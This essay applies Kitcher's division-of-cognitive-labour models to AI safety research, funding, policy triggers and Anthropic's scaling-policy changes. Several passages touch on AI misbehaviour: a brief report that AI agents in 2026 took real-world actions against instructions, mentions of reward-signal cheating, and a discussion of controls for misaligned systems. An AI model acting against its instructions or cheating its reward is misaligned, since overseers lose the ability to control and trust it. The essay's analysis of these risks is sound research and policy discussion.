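In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990) asks whether researchers who each reason well can do badly as a group. He imagines chemistry in 1787, when the old phlogiston theory was competing with Lavoisier's new chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April, the evidence favours the old theory by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier's experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides over a two-point shift as soon as the news arrives. Kitcher thinks that anyone in charge of chemistry would consider this a bad use of its people.

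He would rather have a minority that keeps working on an idea most people reject. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift anyway, and later geologists accepted it.

AI safety could go through the same kind of sudden shift. METR's November 2026 report led a whole group of forecasters to change their forecasts at once. If everyone prepared only for the future they thought most likely, one report like that might lead all the researchers in the theory groups to leave.

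To see what a minority is worth, suppose ten researchers can work on two approaches to the same safety problem, and one success is enough. With $n$ researchers, the first approach works with probability $0.8(1-0.5^n)$ and the second with probability $0.4(1-0.5^n)$. Each extra person therefore closes half of the remaining gap to the approach's ceiling, which is 80% for the first and 40% for the second. If the approaches are independent and $n$ people choose the first, the chance that at least one works is

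$$1-\left[1-0.8(1-0.5^{n})\right]\left[1-0.4(1-0.5^{10-n})\right]$$

| On the first approach | On the second | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 83.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 85.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 40.0% |

The second approach is only half as promising, but it should get four of the ten people because returns diminish quickly. Adding a tenth person to the first approach raises the group's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while having that person work alone on the second raises it by four points.

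All ten researchers can miss this even if they share an accurate forecast. If each asks which approach is more likely to work, they all choose the first. Knowing where the others are doesn't help much, because a researcher comparing the two teams she could join sees an 80% chance of success with nine colleagues and a 20% chance alone. She would have to ask instead how much her own choice changes the group's chance. Kitcher thinks this is an altruistic ideal, quite different from what philosophers usually mean by rationality, and he doesn't want to hide the difference by redefining the word.

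In his main example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and he assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. If method $i$ works with probability $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$, the best number of people on the first method, out of $N$, is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

$k$ measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. Suppose the ceilings are 0.6 and 0.3, and each person again closes half the gap. The formula gives 5.5, so five or six of the ten should use the better method. The group's chance of success rises from 60% to 87%. This gain is much larger than in the independent case because the second method now works only when the first would have failed.

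Splitting is less attractive when an approach needs a critical mass. Kitcher gives a second formula for this case, in which adding people helps little at first, then helps more, and stops helping once a certain share of the workforce has joined. If that share is less than half, the field can and should fully staff both approaches. If an approach needs everybody, they should all choose the more promising one. A small field therefore can't cover every future, and should leave some out rather than assign one person to each.

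### What gets people to divide the work

Kitcher claims that selfish researchers may divide the work better than high-minded ones. Suppose people care only about winning a prize, and each person on a successful approach is equally likely to win it. With all ten on the first approach, each has an 8% chance of winning. Someone who moves alone to the second has a 20% chance, so people start to move. If each successful approach has its own prize, they stop with seven on the first and three on the second, where nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of success is then 86.6%, almost the highest possible.

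Science usually credits only the first person to make a discovery. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defends this custom as a way of spreading effort among research programmes. He argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little benefit, as is the case for the ten researchers. If there is only one prize, and a coin toss decides who gets it when both approaches work, the ten settle at eight and two. Their chance of success is 85.8%, slightly less than with two prizes, because researchers on the weaker approach now have to compete with those on the favourite.

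Credit is a less reliable guide in AI safety than in chemistry. Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, but a safety technique that works on today's models might fail on a much stronger system, and researchers might not find out until somebody relied on it. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages people from repeating earlier studies. A field that rewarded only the first team to claim a working technique could end up with several techniques that nobody had checked, so funders would have to pay for the checking separately.

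Self-interest also fails when an approach needs a critical mass. Suppose each approach needs five people to reach its ceiling and makes slow progress with fewer, as in Kitcher's second formula. Someone who moves alone to the second approach has a 4% chance of the prize, half her previous chance, so nobody moves. If a laboratory head moves three people together, each of them has a chance of nearly 9%, and the field's chance of success rises from 80% to 85%. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a field more flexible.

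The field doesn't need much coordination to get most of the gain. If each of the ten researchers independently chose the first approach with a probability of 65%, their average chance of success would be 86%. Even if they each tossed a fair coin, it would be 85%. Krakovna similarly suggested in 2017 that AI safety funders could use a lottery to choose among applications that had passed a quality check. A lottery suits a funder that can recognise competent work but can't tell which assumption about future AI is right.

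Apart from the coin tosses, these calculations require people to know how promising each approach is and how many others are working on it. Kitcher admits that this is an idealisation. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticise both his model and Strevens's, and assume that scientists know much less. They treat research approaches as points in a landscape that scientists can learn about only by exploring it. That seems closer to AI safety, where nobody has measured the chance that a line of research will succeed.

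#### When good communication does harm

Learning from one another can also end a useful disagreement too early. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) models scientists who test whichever option they currently think is best, share their results and update their beliefs. A run of misleading results can persuade all of them to drop the better option. After that nobody tests it, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. Zollman's example is research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and they treated acid as the cause until Warren and Marshall's work in the 1980s.

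Zollman finds that a group can keep testing both options longer if its members see fewer of one another's results or if they start with extreme beliefs. But when both conditions hold, its members never stop disagreeing and the group fails to settle on the better option.

Restricting information would be a bad remedy in AI safety, because a finding that a model is dangerous has to reach other developers quickly. Some stubbornness seems much less harmful. A theory group that carries on after one alarming forecast is useful to the field, as long as enough evidence would eventually change its mind.

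#### Skills, careers and funders

Real researchers, unlike the ten in the example, aren't interchangeable, and this makes it easier to divide the work. A mathematician might add little to a team that tests models but a great deal to a theory group. When a forecast changes, the people who can switch most easily should move first, and many of the others shouldn't move at all.

Career stage can have a similar effect, since it changes which futures a person can influence. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, too late for the foundation's early future but in time for the other two.

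People who choose the weaker approach take a personal risk, since their work will probably fail and somebody else will get the credit. Kitcher lists personal investment, perseverance and national loyalty among the things that keep them working on it. A funder can help more directly, by offering longer grants or by judging work on its quality instead of its success.

Funders are the closest thing the field has to a central planner, but they can make the same mistake as the ten researchers. If five foundations read the same forecast and each funds its first choice without checking what the others are funding, they will all support the same kind of work.

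### How the AI safety field spreads its effort

By 2017, the differing assumptions that Krakovna described had divided the field's work. Safety researchers in companies tended to assume that future AI would resemble present systems, an assumption that favours experiments on those systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumed less similarity, which favours deriving safety properties from first principles.

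She also found gaps within single topics. Most proposals for preventing unwanted side effects used fairly concrete methods, and she wanted more people to work out what a side effect is. Work on systems that cheat their reward signal had plenty of abstract ideas but too few experiments. She thought grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, had helped by bringing in researchers with different backgrounds.

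The field's present spread is harder to describe, though Ord suspects it leans towards early arrival. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. In Zollman's terms, they look like a well-connected group that could drop an option too soon.

Better information is available about one part of the field, American political advocacy. In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and thinks many of them will want to spend money on AI safety. He warns that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to receive the money, and that most of them have made the same political bet.

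He illustrates the bet with the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, paid for advertisements against Trahan.

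In Leicht's view, these groups had decided that waiting would get them a better law. They had also joined a very broad alliance, including labour unions and child-safety groups, that would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow safety rules. He considers both decisions reasonable, but the problem is that nearly the whole movement depends on them.

The first decision depends partly on when people expect transformative AI, although Leicht doesn't describe it that way. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, a better law in 2029 may come too late. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 has time to wait. A field robust to both dates would have some groups holding out for a better law and others seeking a deal now.

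Leicht wants "a roster of uncorrelated bets", with separate organisations that can talk to hawkish Republicans, pro-technology moderates and left-wing populists. The potential donors disagree about nearly everything. Some want companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, others think gradual public release is the only safe way, and some want to nationalise the companies. If they find only a few places to send their money, they will either overfund those few or give nothing.

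A new group also needs time to hire senior staff, build a reputation and test its messages. Leicht therefore advises established funders to start organisations before the money arrives, and future donors to announce early what they would support.

The argument for concentrating the money is that a single coalition with a single strategy does better in politics. Leicht replies that once a group has persuaded a few politicians to care, extra money achieves little because it goes into expensive contests. He cites a New York primary in which Alex Bores, a candidate who championed AI safety, lost the nomination despite $19 million in support. One primary is weak evidence about what political spending achieves. Leicht also admits to some bias because he liked the bill.

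Political bets interfere with one another more than research approaches do. If one safety group offers to give up state laws, it weakens another group's threat to block any such deal. The calculation for the ten researchers leaves out this interference, so it probably overstates what the movement would gain by splitting. Leicht accepts that splitting would cause some infighting, and thinks competition might produce better proposals. That argument is more convincing while nobody knows which policy would work than it would be during the final negotiations on a bill.

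### Steps that opposed forecasts both support

Agreeing on particular steps avoids this interference. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, a very different account of AI's future. It predicted gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. That July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

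Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it concerns *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal at all.

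They also agreed that AI might outscore experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, yet they wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only just agreed. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

That last prediction now looks doubtful, given Lifland and colleagues' later forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That milestone is easier to reach than strong AGI, but they expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI does the research. The agreement on policy has held up better because the recommended steps don't depend on a date.

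| Shared step | What the two sides still dispute |
|---|---|
| Fund alignment research, and build controls that work even on a misaligned system | Whether such controls will hold once AI is far more capable than people |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and data centres | Whether people should ever hand over important decisions (the *AI 2027* side might, after rigorous proof of safety) |
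| Make developers disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers | No stated dispute |
| Build technical expertise inside government | No stated dispute |
| Encourage the spread of useful AI through the economy | Whether slow adoption will go on limiting AI's effects |
| Watch for a secret *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI | Whether automated research would cause one, or run into limits such as a lack of real-world data |

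The dispute over controls matters most for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that controlling AI without solving alignment doesn't even seem particularly hard. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree for weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail against superhuman ones. Both sides can therefore support the same research budget while disagreeing about whether the research is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

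The two sides also read the same evidence differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The *AI 2027* side accepts a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness but thinks it is smaller. It treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

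Narayanan and Kapoor advise against averaging the two forecasts and planning for something in between, because each account has its own explanation of how technology changes society, and a mixture may contradict itself. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong. A planner who accepted this would keep the two futures separate and look for steps that help in both. Narayanan and Kapoor think common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs.

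RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two broader goals that people in polarised debates could work towards. One is a way for humans and AI to coexist in which people keep real influence over events. The other is enough stability between rival powers to build that coexistence. People can accept both goals and still disagree about every policy, so the list of steps in the joint statement is more useful to a legislator.

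But people who agree on a step may still disagree about what they would give up for it. The Great American AI Act would have strengthened the government's technical capacity and made state rules for frontier developers easier to enforce, which is close to two of the shared steps. Safety groups still fought it because of the state laws they would have lost. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that even the relatively easy measures would be very hard to achieve. The statement's six signatories also don't represent the whole debate. None of them wants to halt AI development now, for example, or opposes regulation altogether.

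### Sorting policies by the timelines they need

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they make sense regardless of when AI arrives. They first consider a popular shortcut, which is to argue that governments should prepare for early AI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, governments will only have trained some experts and built some testing facilities too soon.

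They think this argument proves too much, because a small chance of catastrophe could justify almost any precaution. The harms of excessive precaution are also easy to overlook. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, limits on open development concentrate power in a few firms, and nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. They propose looking first for actions that are worth taking in either case.

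They class several investments as robust across scenarios. For governments, these are deep technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they are safety research and testing, and for research funders, better forecasting and better measurement of what AI can do. Most of these build general capacity instead of depending on one technical design, so they should remain useful even if a new way of building AI replaces the present one.

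Other policies depend on assumptions about when AI will arrive. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that it will arrive soon, while waiting to see how jobs change assumes that it won't. Sarma and colleagues want planners to state these assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

Some policies can be only partly postponed. A government can reasonably hold back payments to displaced workers until it sees people losing their jobs. But it takes years to pass the laws, set aside the money and build the retraining programmes, so that work has to start before anyone knows whether workers will need it. If the government postponed the whole policy, it would have no system for making the payments in an emergency.

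One of their classifications is doubtful. They say support for American AI research, computing infrastructure and talent should continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and starting is expensive. This policy may be robust to different arrival dates, but it could still fail if the danger is greater than expected. Someone like Barnett or Scher, who thinks the race itself could lead to disaster, would object to much of this support on any timeline.

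Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND report, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Models trained on the public debate will probably repeat ideas already popular in it. That is a reason not to treat the sorting's overlap with the joint statement as independent confirmation, though the sorting may still be right. The sorting also rests on argument alone, since Sarma and colleagues didn't test the policies in a set of simulated futures to see which ones still worked.

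### When the shared steps are too mild

A step that both sides support is likely to be better than doing nothing, whichever side's expected future arrives. But to be robust, a plan must also compare well with the alternatives, and the best alternative in the worst future may be one that only one side would accept.

Suppose a government can do nothing, take the shared steps, or take them and also halt frontier development. The table gives invented losses for each option in two futures, in percentage points of catastrophic risk. The losses from a halt include the benefits people would miss, converted into the same unit.

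| Option | AI is a normal technology | AI is extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 40 |
| Shared steps | 1 | 35 |
| Shared steps and a halt | 5 | 15 |

The shared steps beat doing nothing in both futures, so everyone can endorse them. But they have a regret of 20 in the dangerous future, while the halt has a regret of 4 in the normal one. The halt also has the lower expected loss for anyone who thinks the dangerous future has more than a one-in-six chance. These numbers aren't evidence about a real halt, whose effects people dispute, but they show how a policy can have everyone's support and still leave most of the danger in place.

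Time is the other limit. Some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready by then. They conclude that governments should start immediately, with the quickest measures first. They say that on the shortest timelines, most of the forecasting research they propose wouldn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive before anyone could use the results.

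The best argument for the shared steps is that they could reveal which future is coming. If a company's AI began to improve itself rapidly, disclosure rules, auditors and whistleblowers could alert outsiders in time to respond. The warning would help only if somebody had already prepared a response. A government might learn from audits that it needed an agreement with China, but audits wouldn't supply the verification technology that the AI Futures Project found missing.

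Preparing that response is a job for a minority, like the second approach in Kitcher's model. People who expect AI to be a normal technology have little reason to work on verifying a halt. It takes only a few people who expect the worst, and funders who will tolerate a project that will probably never be used. The invented foundation could pay for independent audits, which nearly everyone supports, and make a smaller grant for verification technology if it found that no other funder was supporting it.

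## Setting triggers and changing course

The invented foundation can revise its January 2027 plan when its grants come up for renewal, although the example has so far treated that choice as final. By 2029 the board will know things that nobody knows now. To make use of that knowledge, the planners can write an *adaptive plan*, in which they choose a first step, keep several later steps available, and agree in advance which observations would make them switch. Such a plan needs the signposts from assumption-based planning and also *triggers*, the signpost values at which a stated change or review is due.

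### Adaptive pathways

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out the best-known method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their case. For each possible action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objectives, called its *adaptation tipping point*. For example, a dike might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. People who disagree about the climate can still agree on this tipping point, because it is a condition and not a date. The dike would last a hundred years if the sea rose by 5 millimetres a year, and fifty if it rose by 10.

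The planners then ask which actions could take over at each tipping point, and draw the possible sequences like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations along the way where the planners can switch to another action. Some first actions leave several later options open, while others leave none. The planners choose a route, list what they will monitor, and prepare corrections in case the plan goes off course.

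London's flood defences are the standard example. The Thames Barrier, which began operating in 1982, and the walls along the estuary protect about 1.4 million people. In its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2012), the Environment Agency assumed the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but it also checked which measures could cope with 2.7 metres. It scheduled maintenance and smaller improvements first, and put off the expensive choice of a successor to the barrier until about 2050. In the meantime it would track ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the defences, and review the plan every ten years.

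After the first full review, in 2023, the agency brought two dates forward. It now wants to raise the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050 instead of 2065, and to decide on the barrier's future by 2040 instead of 2050. Whatever it chooses should be in place by 2070.

A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because it takes thirty years to get from the decision to the finished defences. If an action fails at level $L$, the level rises at rate $r$, and a replacement takes $d$ years to build, work has to begin at $L - rd$. Suppose some defences can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea level rise and $d$ is 30. At 5 millimetres a year, builders can start once the sea has risen by 45 centimetres, which is ninety years away. If the rate doubles to 10 millimetres a year, they have to start at 30 centimetres, which is thirty years away, so the wait falls by two thirds.

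Many measures of AI capability grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, so their triggers have to come earlier still. If a measure doubles every $T$ months and the response takes $d$ months, the response has to start at

$$\frac{L}{2^{d/T}}$$

Suppose the foundation needs a year to prepare for AI that can complete a two-week software project (80 working hours) on its own. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of research-like tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the trigger to start preparing should be AI completing tasks of about 24 hours. If the doubling time is four months, the trigger should be 10 hours.

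The foundation's own pathways have tipping points too. Urgent work loses its value when developers abandon today's training methods. Foundational work takes about ten years, so the last chance to start it in time comes about ten years before transformative AI arrives, and nobody will be able to tell when that date has passed.

### What waiting is worth

Because it still has much to learn, the board could keep the whole budget for a year and see what happens. To test whether this makes sense, we can leave out the middle future and assume that the early and late ones are equally likely. As in the earlier table, urgent work is worth 10 in the early future and 2 in the late one, while foundations are worth 1 and 12. If the board commits now, its best choice is foundations, with an expected value of 6.5.

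Suppose that waiting a year costs 40% of the payoff in the early future and 5% in the late one. These are roughly the shares of the remaining time that a year uses up, since AI arrives after thirty months in one future and eighteen years in the other. If the board then learned for certain which future it was in, waiting would be worth

$$0.5 \times (0.6 \times 10) + 0.5 \times (0.95 \times 12) = 8.7$$

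No real signal is that good. If the signal is right with probability $q$ in either future and the board follows it, the value of waiting is

$$0.5\,[6q + 0.6(1-q)] + 0.5\,[11.4q + 1.9(1-q)] = 1.25 + 7.45q$$

If the signal is right 70% of the time, this comes to 6.47, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. The signal has to be right slightly more than 70% of the time to justify keeping the money in the bank.

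But the board can also act while it waits. Suppose the budget covers five years and the foundation spends the first fifth of it on urgent work, in one-year grants. If the signal points to the early future, it carries on. If the signal points to the late one, it moves the remaining four fifths to foundations, which lose only 5% by starting a year late. Assuming that payoffs are proportional to money, the three plans compare like this:

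| Plan | Perfect signal | Signal right 70% of the time | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to foundations now | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 8.7 | 6.47 | 6.0 |
| Start with urgent work, then continue or switch | 9.76 | 7.50 | 6.0 |

Starting with urgent work is now the best plan even with the unreliable signal, although urgent work alone is worth less than foundations. The plan only needs a signal that is right about 57% of the time. Urgent work is a good first step because a year's delay harms it a lot but hardly affects foundations, and because the grants end quickly.

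The gain disappears if nothing informative happens during the year. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive and warns that treating it as permission to delay is one of the bluntest and least effective responses. If the signal is perfect but comes only with the event, it comes too late for urgent work to achieve anything. Waiting is then worth 0 in the early future and at most 11.4 in the late one, for an average of at most 5.7, which is worse than committing now.

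Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make a similar argument about regulation in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. In systems where harm spreads quickly, the case for intervening may get weaker as evidence accumulates, contrary to the usual assumption, because an intervention based on good evidence can come too late to work. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is.

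Ord's claim is about when the uncertainty will end, but partial evidence can arrive earlier. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic changed several forecasts before anyone had fully automated AI research. The estimate was rough, though, and a funder would have learned much less from it than from the perfect signal in the table.

### Signposts that stop working

A signpost can go out of date before anyone uses it. In their table of indicators from early 2026, Sarma and colleagues put the best models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation, and on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Another chapter of the same report seems to contradict the ARC-AGI-2 assessment. It gives scores of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as of 20 February.

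By September the FrontierMath entry was out of date as well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When ARC-AGI-3, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-2, was released in March, the best models scored under 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, the ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A funder who in February had picked "expert level on FrontierMath" as a distant warning might have had to act on it seven months later.

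There had been an earlier hint that this could happen. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath's problems to resist AI for at least several years. Previous models had solved about 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25%.

High scores can also overstate a model's ability. When researchers hid an answer option in questions from MMLU, an older exam-style test, GPT-4 guessed it 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's result. Sarma and colleagues, who describe all three cases,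 want independent organisations to run evaluations and keep replacing the questions. A foundation should probably not base a trigger on a score that the tested company can influence.

Other signposts fail when the thing they track moves beyond the range they can measure reliably. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

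This is a problem for both versions of the foundation's trigger. AI had already passed the 10-hour trigger by May, so a funder who needed a year to prepare should have started before then. The 24-hour trigger is beyond what METR can reliably measure, and so is one that Sarma and colleagues suggest, which is that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks.

Their other suggested trigger is that AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. This doesn't require a test, but people would have to agree on what to count. A company might let AI write nearly all its code while people choose every experiment. It would be past the trigger if the measure is lines of code, but far below it if the measure is research decisions.

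Even a sound measurement needs a well-chosen threshold. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage an organisation's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Collecting the data is also expensive, and without steady funding, monitoring is reduced to occasional checks that come too late to give warning. Companies also have a reason to prefer vague thresholds, because precise ones limit what their managers can do when competition increases.

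### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known trigger in AI safety was a promise by Anthropic, and its history shows how a trigger can fail even when the measurements work. In September 2023 the company published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which committed it to stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as the first policy of its kind and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

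In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. The original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew the company's ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

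In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, says the company would still delay a dangerous model while it had a significant lead. But Anthropic no longer promises to stop if a competitor has already released a comparable or better model, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* explains. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which outside experts review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a change from a binary trigger to a more flexible response.

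Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation as reasons.

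Another difficulty was that the evidence could be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models' risk was low. Nine months later, after an expensive trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A policy with a single threshold between safe and dangerous doesn't fit a situation where it can be unclear for a year or more which side a model is on.

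Anthropic's argument about competitors shows a flaw in the old trigger. The signpost was the capability of Anthropic's own models, but the value of pausing also depended on what other companies did. A pause that other companies join could prevent a catastrophe, while a pause by one company might only change which company causes it. A promise that accounted for this from the start might have lasted longer.

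But the new condition also has a flaw. If every company reserved the right to continue once a competitor had released a comparable model, the least careful company could free all the others from their promises by releasing such a model first, and nobody would stop even though each was following its policy.

Observers disagree on whether the change was right. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It also thinks the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but says people had relied on the promises and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later.

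A planner who thinks only about flexibility can easily overlook that other people also make plans based on a published trigger. In 2026, Mengesha still listed firm commitments to halt among the strengths of AI companies' policies. A government that had postponed regulation because of those commitments would have had to start again in February.

#### Pauses without a published threshold

Anthropic later slowed down anyway. It and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. According to Fortune (2026), the AI commentator Roon asked the industry to pause "proactively" next time, before anyone lost control of a system.

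On 30 November Anthropic announced what it called a proactive delay, pushing back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It is also moving more than a hundred employees from teams that build models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which is at least weak evidence against the idea that investors punish every delay.

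The delay supports Anthropic's claim that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. It also shows the drawback for outsiders, who know the review date but must leave the company to decide whether its progress is satisfactory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but nobody outside the company can observe that trigger.

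More definite rules may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy covering both the speed of AI research and the release of dangerous models. But the terms can change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

Another approach is to make it possible for the whole industry to stop, without yet deciding when it should. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June Anthropic argued that the world should have a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development, and said it would help build the systems this requires. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. The two positions are compatible, because a government that orders a pause needs a way to check that everyone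 has stopped. Building these systems early keeps a pause available as a pathway that would otherwise close.

### Triggers for action and triggers for review

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers based on observable indicators, which seems to conflict with their warning against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached near-top scores on tests that were expected to stay hard for years, but policy never changed dramatically in response to any one of these milestones. Sarma and colleagues argue that people can't specify the right threshold in advance and disagree about what it means once it is reached, and that the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

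The two recommendations fit together if a trigger starts a review and people then decide what to do. But the same history could support stricter rules. Nobody acted when AI passed a professional examination, which isn't surprising because nobody had promised to. A trigger that only starts a discussion may also lead to no action.

Kolt and colleagues found that major AI rules and frameworks have procedures for amendment but do not specify what information should prompt one. It is unclear, for instance, what the European Union would have to learn before adding a system to the high-risk list in its AI Act. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to cover every contingency also fail. Their table also includes a more drastic change, President Trump's revocation of his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, little more than a year after it was issued.

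A funder can sensibly make minor, reversible actions automatic and leave major ones to judgement. The foundation could stop making new commitments of more than two years as soon as a trigger is reached, without a vote, and give the board a month to decide about existing grants. A false alarm would then delay a few grants by a month. If even the pause on new commitments required a vote, a divided board could fail to act.

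Amodei proposes a rule of this type, under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous for the delay to apply, which avoids the problem that defeated the older promise. Someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more powerful, and 14 days may be too short to find much.

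### Reacting too much

Planners who watch the news closely can also change course too often. The foundation's choice between urgent work and foundations is sensitive in this way. If $p$ is the probability of the early future and only the early and late futures are possible, urgent work is better when

$$10p + 2(1-p) > p + 12(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 53%. A board whose estimate moved between 50% and 56% every few months would keep reversing itself, and each reversal would disrupt researchers who had just started.

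Suppose that each switch loses 2 points because staff leave and projects end half finished. The board should then move from foundations to urgent work only when $p$ rises above 63%, and move back only when $p$ falls below 42%. Between those values, the board should continue its current work. The more points a switch loses, the wider this range becomes.

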